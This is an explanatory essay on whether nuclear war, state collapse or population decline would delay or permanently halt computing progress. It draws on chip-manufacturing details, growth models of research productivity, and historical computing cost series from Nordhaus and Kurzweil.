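# Would nuclear war or state collapse halt computing progress, and how much does government capacity matter?

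## What it would mean for computing progress to halt

Computers have been getting cheaper and more powerful for about eighty years. The best-known description of this trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles regularly, roughly every two years since the 1970s. Many forecasts of the coming century assume that something like this will continue. It is an open question whether a nuclear war or the collapse of major states would delay the trend, set it back or end it, and how far the trend depends on capable governments.

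The answer matters to people who think about the long-term future, because many of the dates they forecast depend on the price of computation. One example is whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a person's brain in software. According to the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, estimates of the computing power required range from 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second, and steady growth in supercomputers would reach the low estimate in 2019 and the high one in 2111. The Chinese machine LineShine already exceeds the low estimate, at about 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The high estimate is still nearly 25 orders of magnitude away, and any date for reaching it assumes decades of unbroken growth.

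A thirty-year pause would delay such a date by about thirty years, while a permanent stop would mean it never arrived. Anyone who thinks in centuries will care much more about whether a war would cause a pause or a permanent stop than about how long a pause would last. Some people would not regret a pause, because they regard brain emulation as dangerous. *Slowing Moore's Law* is mostly about whether governments could deliberately slow chip making.

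### What progress consists of

Computing progress here means growth in how much computation a given sum of money buys and in what the best machines can do. A catastrophe would affect some sources of this progress more than others.

Cheaper hardware is the most familiar form of computing progress. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from a research company, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval for the annual gain is 36% to 66%. Epoch AI takes peak performance from specification sheets, so the gain on real work may differ. After adjusting for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

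Larger machines come mostly from higher spending, which lets builders link more chips together and run them for longer. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computation therefore accounts for a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest. By the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had reached 1.4% of US GDP, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A war that impoverished the world could therefore take away its largest machines even if no knowledge of chipmaking were lost.

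Better algorithms don't require a factory. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting method takes about 20 million on the same computer. Such a method survives in books and in people's memories, and a programmer can use it on any computer that still works.

### Delay, regression and permanent halt

In a delay, progress stops or reverses and then resumes within a few decades. Chip prices would jump, the record for the fastest machine would stand for years, and some factories would shut down. But engineers, designs and toolmakers would still exist somewhere, and new chips would eventually outperform the old ones.

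Regression means that a society can no longer make the computers it once made. Its people might go on using existing computers for a long time, so the loss could be easy to miss until something broke. Technicians would then take a replacement processor from a scrapped machine or fit a cruder one, because no plant they could buy from made an equivalent.

A permanent halt means computing never again passes the level it reached before the catastrophe. A society that kept making 2026-standard chips forever, but never better ones, would fit this definition even though its computing had not regressed.

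Nobody living through a permanent halt could identify it by observation, since each year would look like another year of a long interruption. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about the collapse of civilisation in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They treat the length of a collapse and the possibility of recovery as separate matters, and note that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery will never come. A claim of permanence therefore needs a reason why recovery would stay out of reach. Regression can last any length of time. A society that lost its chip factories and rebuilt them in twenty years would have gone through both a regression and a delay.

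Ordinary lulls also make a halt harder to identify, so a year or two of little change in one series is weak evidence that progress has stopped. The November 2026 edition of the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, contained only 27 new machines, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and the top ten did not change. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the list's compilers attribute the lull to AI companies buying up memory and other components, not to slower technical progress. In Epoch AI's price series, performance per dollar grew at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of chips took over.

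### How a chip is made

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon about the size of a fingernail. A common one has roughly 30 layers of components and wiring, according to Intel's *What are Semiconductors*. It uses billions of microscopic switches called transistors.

Engineers first design the circuit with specialised software. Designing the Pentium 4, an Intel processor from 2000 with 42 million transistors, took hundreds of engineers five years, according to Brown and Linden (2005), quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*. A beam of electrons then copies the finished pattern onto plates of ultra-pure quartz. These plates, called photomasks in Samsung's *a short introduction to semiconductor fabrication*, work somewhat like stencils.

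The next stage happens in a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines lay down a film of material. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, and a lens shrinks the image onto the wafer. A gas or liquid etches away the unneeded material, polishing levels the surface, and the cycle repeats with a different mask for the next layer. At the end, according to Intel, diamond saws cut the wafer into separate chips, and the working ones go to other plants for assembly and testing.

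Making a chip takes more than a thousand process steps, according to KLA, a company that makes inspection equipment for fabs. The defects it looks for are often smaller than 10 nanometres, while a human hair is around 75,000 nanometres wide. If a chip needs a thousand steps, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, and a single failure ruins the chip, then 37% of chips work. If the success rate per step falls to 99%, about one chip in 23,000 works. Real fabs can catch and correct some errors, so this model overstates the losses, but it suggests why a new owner with the right machines and manuals might still produce scrap. Part of what keeps the failure rate down is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey.

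Using computers requires far less than this. It takes a working machine, electricity and someone who can do repairs. Survivors of a catastrophe could keep using existing computers for years after the last chip factory closed.

To make ordinary chips, a society needs working fabs, masks, pure chemicals, trained staff and a lot of steady power. *Slowing Moore's Law* puts one plant's power demand at 55 to 65 megawatts and says some plants have more than 40 miles of pipe for ultrapure water.

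Advancing the leading edge takes all of that, plus continuing research, new generations of tools, and investment that only huge sales can repay. A leading-edge chip is one made with the most advanced manufacturing process in use at the time. A fab cost about $2 billion in 2004, and by 2015 the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC was planning one at more than $26 billion. Few firms can keep up. A 2012 count found 20 manufacturers working at the old 130-nanometre standard and only five at the newest one, 20 to 22 nanometres.

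The essay distinguishes two ways computing progress could halt. If research stopped everywhere, manufacturers could find some further savings in existing processes, but these gains would soon run out. If research continued but every fab were destroyed, engineers could apply what they knew only by making chips by hand, in small batches, at rising cost. A nuclear war could stop some research and destroy some fabs, in proportions that depend on where the bombs fell.

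### States, capacity and collapse

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which includes collecting taxes, keeping order, enforcing rules, and running or funding large projects. The Manhattan Project is an extreme example, in which the United States government built the atomic bomb with about 130,000 employees and $2 billion, or $25 to 30 billion in 2012 dollars. *Slowing Moore's Law* compares this with TSMC's plan to spend a similar amount on a single chip factory. Governments still matter when a company can plan spending on that scale, because a company cannot so easily supply the reliable power grid, open ports, courts that enforce contracts, and protection from attack that the factory needs.

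A state's capacity is different from its size, which is how much it spends or how many people it employs, usually as a share of the economy. A government can employ many people and still fail to collect its taxes. Singapore's government spends a much smaller share of national income than most European governments do, but few people would call it weak. A finding that large public budgets help or hurt invention therefore does not establish whether capable government helps or hurts it.

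A state collapses when its government can no longer keep order and provide basic services across its territory. Somalia is the usual modern example. President Siad Barre fled the capital in January 1991, armed factions divided the country, and for years it had no functioning central government.

Recognising a collapse is easier than working out how it affected technology. In a rough draft of 2019–20 on stagnation after catastrophes, Luisa Rodriguez describes the rapid industrial growth of Song dynasty China, which brought water-powered textile machinery and a huge increase in cast iron output. That growth stalled in the mid-thirteenth century with the fall of the dynasty. It might have continued if the state had survived, or China might have lacked some other ingredient and stalled anyway. Rodriguez finds no consensus among scholars, and the same doubt applies to any modern case in which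 a state and an industry collapse together.

The number of states that collapse matters too. If only one does, firms elsewhere keep making chips, its engineers can emigrate, and whoever restores order can buy computers from abroad. The main exception is a state whose plants nobody else can match. Losing several chip-producing states at once would be far worse. China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States together held 87% of the world's wafer capacity in September 2025, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, and one fab often cannot replace another. Countries outside that group would still have universities, working computers and functioning governments, but they would have to rebuild the industry without most of its suppliers.

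Civilisational collapse goes further. It is a large and lasting loss of industry, institutions and technology across much of the world, with many people still alive. Sienicki and Sienicki define it in similar terms and decline to set a numerical threshold. That seems right, though people with different thresholds in mind could disagree about whether a given disaster would qualify.

Nuclear war could lead to any of these, or none of them. A government might survive the destruction of its fabs, or it might fall while its fabs are undamaged but lack power, staff or customers. Estimates of bomb damage therefore cannot replace evidence about state collapse, or vice versa.

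### The available evidence

Economists have theories of why growth would or wouldn't resume after a disaster, and long data series show what happened to computing during past wars and depressions. Historians can compare bombed cities and broken scientific communities with similar ones that escaped damage, and can follow Soviet computing through the end of the Soviet state. Other researchers model the damage from nuclear war, trace the supply chain for chips, or study technologies that societies lost and how long it took to recover them. Research on the role of government includes statistical comparisons of countries and case studies of programmes. Forecasters have also estimated how likely war and collapse are to interrupt AI development.

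The main weakness of all this evidence is that nobody has fought an industrial world war with nuclear arsenals on both sides. *Slowing Moore’s Law* notes that Moore's Law has continued through decades of generous government research subsidies, without a major war in the countries that matter most to it, and has never been through "a multilateral thermonuclear exchange". Its long record shows how computing grows in fairly good conditions, so any answer about very bad ones has to extrapolate from disasters that were smaller or of another kind.

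## Theories of why progress would resume or stop

Extrapolating from smaller disasters to a nuclear war requires a theory of what keeps technology advancing. Philosophers have asked whether technological development could stop permanently while people are still alive, and economists have asked how much it slows when fewer people work on it.

### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectured in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". He calls this the technological completion conjecture.

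He sets no date for this, and he doesn't think the outcome depends on which research people fund in the short term. Even if everyone neglects one line of work, general advances in instruments and understanding should eventually make it easy enough to need only a tiny effort. Suppose computers a thousand times better than today's are physically possible. If the conjecture is true and research continues, somebody will eventually build them, perhaps without silicon.

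The conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve however long people tried, or people might do research forever and never develop some technology that they could have developed. Even if it is true, the conjecture doesn't show that progress would resume after a civilisational collapse, because it applies only if development efforts continue, and a collapse might effectively end them.

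Bostrom argues separately that a permanent end to progress is unlikely. Every collapse in the historical record was local, and other advanced societies carried on. He accepts that nuclear war could bring down civilisation everywhere at once, but finds it "hard to think of a plausible collapse" that people survive and can never rebuild from. That claim rests mainly on what he could imagine, so his arguments against a permanent plateau are more useful.

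One theory concerns difficulty. If progress requires many hard but feasible steps, adding more steps only delays it. Difficulty would stop progress for good only if the next advance required a hugely complex, error-intolerant system that nobody could build by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. Although a modern fab is a little like such a system, because its thousand-step process tolerates few errors, engineers developed it by starting with crude chips that worked and sold, then improving them step by step. A society that had lost the modern fab could in principle repeat those steps.

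Survivors might also choose to give up advanced technology, perhaps because they blamed it for the war. Bostrom argues that to halt progress, every country and underground group would have to keep to that choice for tens of thousands of years.

Bostrom also thinks an endless cycle of collapse and recovery is unlikely. If each recovery has a 10% chance of escaping whatever causes the collapses, the chance that twenty in a row fail to escape is about 12%, and it shrinks with each further recovery. But twenty collapses could take many thousands of years. His arguments are about whether progress ever resumes, so they are compatible with an interruption longer than recorded history.

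### Why survivors might or might not start again

The most obvious reason to expect computing progress to resume is that knowledge would survive. Survivors would have textbooks and working machines to take apart, and some of them would probably be engineers. They would also know that computers are possible and useful, which nobody knew for certain in 1900.

Computing progress is also more likely to resume if more regions survive. Suppose ten regions survive, each with a 20% chance per century of restarting chip production. The chance that none succeeds is about 11% within one century and about 1% within two. This assumes that the regions fail independently. If a cold climate or the loss of one essential material holds them all back, recovery may be little more likely with ten regions than with one.

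Competition between regions would also help computing progress resume. A region with computers could design better weapons and run larger organisations than its neighbours, which would give them a strong reason to copy it. But regions fighting over food would have little to spare for research, and they might bomb each other's factories.

A restart could also fail for lack of tacit knowledge, which isn't written down and disappears as experienced people die. The market might also be too small. Charles Jones notes in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) that in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, research stops if the population is too small, because an inventor can't sell enough to cover the cost of inventing. Chips seem especially exposed to this because fabs are so costly. Survivors might also salvage millions of old processors, all better than anything a first crude factory could make, so the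 factory would have few customers until the old ones wore out.

Attitudes could change too. *Declining fertility rates* (2023) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who suggests on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people naturally resist change. A culture of innovation might therefore be hard to restart once a society had gone a long time without one. The worry is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how long the gap would have to be.

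### Research productivity and research effort

Economists model a technology's growth rate as research productivity times research effort. Effort is the number of researchers, or the number a research budget could hire at the going wage. Research productivity is the rate of improvement that each unit of effort produces. Many growth models assume that research productivity stays constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially forever.

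*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on Moore's law and several other cases. It found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) assumed that the number of transistors on a chip had grown at a constant 35% a year, which means doubling every two years. To measure research effort, they added up research spending by 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided the total by the wage of highly educated workers. For conglomerates, they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. Between 1971 and 2014, effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

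Other ways of counting the industry's spending give falls of 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects one firm's growth. The biggest risk in the main estimate is that it may miss some early research by companies that later vanished, which would exaggerate the rise in effort.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to the working paper, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as it was in the early 1970s, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it isn't surprising that it takes more people than the first did. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists other objections to the general claim that research productivity is falling, including that ideas have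 become cheaper to produce and that the measurements are flawed. The objection to "harder" is fair, but it doesn't change the practical result that for over forty years the chip industry kept up a steady rate of doubling only by constantly expanding its research.

### If half the effort disappears

To work out what a catastrophe would do, one needs an account of why research productivity fell. In one family of models that fits the evidence, each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

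growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Here A is chip density, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder. Density grew at 35% a year while research productivity fell at about 7%, so Bloom and colleagues put β for chips at 7/35, or 0.2. β is above 3 for the US economy as a whole, so diminishing returns are much weaker in chips. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because companies expanded their research so quickly.

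Suppose a war removes half of the research effort but leaves existing knowledge intact. Growth in density immediately drops from 35% to 17.5% a year, so density takes four years to double instead of two. Later growth depends on whether research effort starts to increase again.

If research effort stays at half its former level, density after t years is (1 + 0.035t)^5 times its starting value. After twenty years that is a 14-fold gain, compared with about 1,100-fold on the old trend. Most of the shortfall arises because effort stops growing. If the war had removed nobody but companies had stopped expanding their research, the twenty-year gain would have been about 80-fold. Density keeps growing in this model, but a century after the cut its growth rate has fallen below 4% a year.

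The outcome is much better if effort halves but then resumes growing at 7% a year. The growth rate of density then climbs back towards 35%, reaching 28% after twenty years. In the long run the industry ends up about ten years behind where it would have been, because effort takes that long to double at 7% a year. Even losing 99% of the effort would put it only about 66 years behind.

These results are probably too optimistic about a large loss. In the model, progress is proportional to spending, however little is spent, but half a fab makes no chips. The model also omits the loss of tacit knowledge or of a key supplier. It errs toward pessimism in one respect, because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, so losing half of them may reduce progress by less than half. Bloom and colleagues allow for this in one robustness check by raising effort to the power of 3/4, in which case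 halving effort would cut growth by about 40% at first.

### A slow halt without a war

Research effort could also shrink because people have fewer children. UN figures from 2019 put the average number of children per woman at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. A stable population needs slightly more than two. Most growth theory assumes a constant or growing population. Jones instead asked what happens in the same models when the population shrinks forever.

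He calls the outcome the Empty Planet. Fewer people look for new ideas each year, so the flow of ideas falls towards zero and the stock of knowledge approaches a ceiling. Suppose knowledge initially grows at 1% a year while the population shrinks at the same rate. If research productivity is constant, income per person levels off at about 2.7 times its starting value. If ideas also get harder to find, at roughly the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy, income per person levels off only 60% to 90% above its starting value.

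The ceiling for chips would be much higher. Putting their β of 0.2 and growth of 35% a year into Jones's formula, with research effort shrinking by 1% a year, gives a final density about 33,000 times the starting one. That is 15 doublings, or thirty years of progress at the old pace, but reaching half the final density would take about 190 years. The calculation ignores physical limits on component size. It also assumes that chip research shrinks along with the population from the start, but the industry could keep hiring a larger share of the remaining people for some time.

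Jones distinguishes a small population from a shrinking one. In his model, a small but stable population keeps finding new ideas, and living standards rise without limit, though more and more slowly. A war that killed half of humanity would leave a small population, but it would lead to an Empty Planet only if the survivors then failed to replace themselves, generation after generation.

The model also assumes that knowledge is never lost. Jones points out that if knowledge decays at a steady rate, a shrinking population's living standards fall instead of levelling off. He mentions Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years. Michael Kremer, the economist who drew attention to that case, thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole.

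Hanson bases a forecast on a similar idea in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and he expects population to peak in about thirty years and the economy to shrink after that. He therefore expects innovation to "grind to a halt" and not restart until well after fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries later.

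Hanson estimates how much innovation remains by comparing the total output of a shrinking economy with that of a growing one. An economy that halves every H years has a finite total output over an infinite future. An economy of the same initial size that doubles every D years produces that total in D × log2(1 + H/D) years. Hanson takes D as 23.9 years, the world's doubling time since 1980. If women have 1.48 children on average, population halves every 60 years, and the formula gives 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives about 73 more years' worth of innovation at the recent pace. Other fertility rates give between 58 and 92 years' worth.

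He doesn't expect the pause to last forever. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he predicts that population will eventually grow again through insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. But he thinks these groups would discard many of today's values and innovations, so computing might not recover soon after population does. A pause of several centuries would be too long to count as a delay, but it wouldn't be a permanent halt.

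The assumption that innovation is proportional to the economy doesn't fit chips very well. At Hanson's own growth rates, the world economy expanded about fourfold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort on chips rose 18-fold, so a profitable field can grow much faster than the economy around it, though not forever. One reader of the essay questioned the direction of cause and effect, commenting that innovation made population growth possible. The reader added that better institutions could produce more innovation than today's do, even with a tenth of the people. Fertility could also rise sooner than Hanson expects. His warning about what happens if low fertility lasts for many generations seems reasonable, but his case that it will last that long seems much weaker.

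### AI systems as researchers

Jones and Hanson both say that AI could prevent the slowdown they describe by doing the work of the missing researchers. In their models, progress depends on the amount of research, whether people or AI systems do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the case at length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, they say, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster. Once AI systems can do about as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate. They think this could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, with smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Chip manufacturing is partly such a field, since engineers have to run physical wafers through machines.

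By 2026 AI systems were doing a lot of the routine work in AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's shift from people writing all the code to agents writing and editing entire files. According to Anthropic figures cited in *RSI Is the New AGI*, its Claude models write 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before its coding agent appeared, and code output per person has risen eightfold. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart described by Willison (2026).

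All of these figures come from companies that sell AI, and they measure activity. An eightfold increase in code may not bring an equal increase in progress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* raises the same problem for science generally, where the indicators that rise with AI use are the ones that are easy to count, and they may not reflect the value of the research.

More direct tests have produced less impressive results. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave six models a task from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated, very uncertainly, that each further 1% gain took 16 hours of human work. The models started from an advanced point in that sequence, and each could spend up to $10,000 on computation.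 According to The Decoder, AI agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples in an orchard. The robot does useful work, but the size of its early harvest is little guide to how well it will pick the higher fruit.

Economists also disagree about what happens if AI automates most research tasks but a few remain slow, and nobody has data that would settle the question. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the two sides. Several models, including one by Jones and Tonetti (2026), imply that the slow tasks hold back everything else. A model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) allows explosive growth despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

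Hanson doubted that human-level AI would arrive before population decline ended innovation. But he estimated that at least 58 years' worth of innovation remains, which seems like a lot given how fast AI has improved recently. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent, while by 2025 the best models outscored PhD-level experts on a test of difficult science questions. AI therefore seems to be a strong reply to the argument that falling fertility will end innovation.

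Automated research is a weaker reply to the argument from war, because AI researchers run on chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that research done by AI could be expanded by adding computation, which bombed fabs and failed power grids would make scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems speed up their own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power, and treats full automation of AI research as insufficient to guarantee it. After a war the supply of working chips might well shrink, which is a harder condition than no growth. However, a trained model is a file that anyone can copy, so a few surviving data centres could give a small group of engineers access to skills they would otherwise lack, for as long as the machines lasted.

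### How much time a catastrophe would cost

Suppose that computing capability falls by a factor F, stagnates for T years, and then regrows at a logarithmic rate g, meaning that it multiplies by e^g every year. The time from the catastrophe until capability is back at its old level is

lost time = T + ln(F)/g

After a hundredfold fall and ten years of stagnation, regrowth at g = 0.37 (about 45% a year) takes a little over 12 years, so the total lost time is about 22 years. At g = 0.03 (about 3% a year), regrowth takes more than 153 years and the total is just over 163. Both rates come from long-run data on the cost of computing, which the next section describes. The table gives the lost time in years for other cases, all with ten years of stagnation.

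| Fall in capability | g = 0.37 | g = 0.10 | g = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 16.2 | 33.0 | 86.8 |
| 100-fold | 22.4 | 56.1 | 163.5 |
| 10,000-fold | 34.9 | 102.1 | 317.0 |

The depth of a fall in computing capability can matter less than how long stagnation lasts and how fast growth resumes. A 10,000-fold fall followed by fast regrowth delays recovery less than a 10-fold fall followed by slow regrowth. At the fast rate, an extra twenty years of stagnation would delay recovery more than a further hundredfold loss of capability.

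The formula also understates the difference between the two rates, since it counts only the time needed to regain the old level. If computing would otherwise have kept growing at 0.37, a society that regrows at the same rate stays 22 years behind that path, while one that regrows at 0.03 falls further behind every year, even after regaining its old level.

The result therefore depends on whether the conditions for fast growth return, and the chip model gives some idea of what those are. With β at 0.2, sustained growth of 0.37 requires research effort to grow by about 7.4% a year, while growth of 0.03 requires only 0.6%. A society that has been set back has an advantage, because the improvements it needs first are the easier ones. If chip density fell 100-fold, research would be about 2.5 times as productive as before the fall, even if the survivors had to rediscover everything. They could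 then match the old growth rate at first with 40% of the old effort, or less if they had manuals and old chips to copy. But they would still have to fund that effort, and keep increasing it, when they might be short of food and electricity.

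## The computing trend through wars and depressions

The fast growth rate in those calculations, 0.37 a year, is for computing in the decades after the Second World War, and the slow rate, 0.03, is for computing before it. Some writers doubt that the war made such a difference. The inventor Ray Kurzweil charted how much computation $1,000 has bought since about 1900, from mechanical calculators through relays and vacuum tubes to chips. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who has extended the chart with newer machines, holds that the world wars, the Great Depression and later recessions did not meaningfully change its course. He thinks the pace of innovation doesn't depend on the economy, even though computer companies may boom or fail.

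If Jurvetson is right, the chart gives us strong reason to expect computing to survive a catastrophe, because it covers the two most destructive wars in history.

### Kurzweil's feedback model

Kurzweil explains the trend in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. His model has two main quantities. V is the speed of computation that a given sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed, because engineers use computers to design better ones:

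V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows at a constant percentage rate, and so does computing speed.

Kurzweil thinks the real trend is faster than this, so he adds N, the resources the world devotes to computation. He assumes that N also grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t), and that knowledge increases at a rate proportional to N times V. The exponential growth rate of knowledge is then c₁c₂N, which rises as N does. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth and says his data match it, with computing power doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005.

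These equations have no term for wars, institutions or destroyed factories. Destroying every fab in the world would not change V, because V depends only on knowledge. Universities, companies and power grids presumably affect how quickly computing turns into new knowledge, but the equations treat that as a constant, c₂. A depression cannot reduce N, because N depends only on the date.

The prediction changes if a war can reduce N, the resources for computing, because the growth rate falls in proportion to N. If a war destroyed 90% of those resources and they stayed at the reduced level, a doubling that used to take one year would take ten. Kurzweil's model therefore assumes the unbroken trend. It also assumes that new knowledge never gets harder to find, which conflicts with the 18-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured for chips.

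He does discuss depressions, but only their effect on the whole economy. He describes recessions, including the Great Depression, as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. Even if that is true of every past recession, it may be a poor guide to war damage, because a depression leaves factories idle but intact, and their owners can reopen them when customers return.

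### What Nordhaus found

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the most careful long series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). It covers the prices and performance of 253 devices, from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

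No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several together. He rated prewar machines mostly by how long they took to add. He rated those built between the war and about 1975 with a formula that combines memory, word length, calculation time and the time to move data in and out, and later ones with standard sets of test programs. To find the cost of a computation, he spread each machine's price over its working life, assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, added operating costs and adjusted for inflation.

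Errors could build up along the chained index, so Nordhaus had a colleague test a Dell computer directly by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The test found the Dell to be 470 billion times as powerful as a person. The index had put it at 410 billion times, which is close given the range it covers.

The data from before 1945 are much weaker. Nordhaus found figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers the figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of an early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three. Many of the machines couldn't multiply, so he assumed their operators multiplied by repeated addition.

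As far as these data go, computing improved by only about 3% a year before the 1940s, much like productivity in the rest of the economy. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120 seconds.

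Then the pace changed abruptly. Nordhaus found that 1944 best divides the series into two trends, although the data can't clearly distinguish it from the years on either side. The cost of a computation fell by 37% a year between 1945 and 1980, and by 64% a year after that.

These are logarithmic rates, like those in the formula for lost time. A 37% fall therefore means a dollar buys about 45% more computation each year, and a 64% fall means about 90% more.

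Nordhaus also estimated the rate decade by decade. The halving times in the table follow from his rates.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 116 years |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

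The figure for the years before 1945 is lower than 3% because it comes from a different statistical method, and its margin of error includes zero improvement.

The break looks real because addition time, which Nordhaus also tracked on its own from 1900 to 1978, improved at very nearly the same pace as his index. This check matters because he changed how he measured performance at almost the same date as the break, which could have created a false one.

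The largest change on record in the computing trend, an acceleration, coincided with the Second World War. Wartime government funding is one likely cause. Jurvetson is wrong that the trend didn't change, but his broader point that the war didn't stop computing still holds.

### Two incompatible histories

Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree badly about the early twentieth century. A doubling every three years is a logarithmic rate of 23%, while at 3% a doubling takes 23 years. Kurzweil fitted this curve to his own data, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

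S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

According to the curve, a dollar bought about 6,000 times as much computation in 1940 as in 1900. If that amount had grown 3% a year, it would have roughly tripled.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of machines. Kurzweil plotted the best value available at each date, whereas Nordhaus estimated early growth from the median machine of each period. But that difference seems unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. Nordhaus's estimates seem safer to rely on, since he says which of his early figures he trusts and how far wrong the rest may be.

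Even so, a chart of the whole century can look smooth despite jumps in the growth rate. Suppose computation per dollar grows at 3% a year from 1900 to 1944, at 37% until 1980 and at 64% until 2000, all in logarithmic terms. The total gain is nearly 12 orders of magnitude. A double exponential curve, like Kurzweil's, drawn through the points for 1900, 1980 and 2000 is within a factor of two of the assumed figure in 1920 and 1960. Its largest error is in 1944, when it is too high by a factor of about 16.

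A 16-fold error takes up only a tenth of the height of a chart covering 12 orders of magnitude. Because the chart has only a few scattered points before 1944, a reader would probably mistake the gap for ordinary variation between machines. The curve would also suggest that growth had sped up gradually over decades, when in this example it jumped from 3% to 37% in a single year.

The same lack of data makes it nearly impossible to test the claim about the Great Depression. If calculators normally improved by 3% a year but stopped improving between 1929 and 1939, the machines of 1939 would have been about 26% worse than otherwise. Nobody could detect that loss, because estimates of a machine's performance can be wrong by a factor of three. A four-year standstill during the First World War would have left machines about 11% worse, which would be even harder to detect.

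Production figures provide slightly better evidence for the First World War. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers made about 120,000 calculating devices between 1901 and 1910 and about 780,000 between 1911 and 1920. These figures cover whole decades, so output could have dropped during the war and recovered afterwards, but they rule out a lasting collapse.

### How regular is Moore's law?

The data on chips are far more plentiful, but people can still misstate the trend. Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the law never described the industry accurately. People often state it as a doubling every 18 months, a figure Gordon Moore never gave. If transistor counts on Intel's processors had doubled that often since the first one in 1971, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.5 billion transistors instead of 42 million. The doubling time also varied, from about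 22 months in the first decade to about 33 months after the 80386 processor appeared and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

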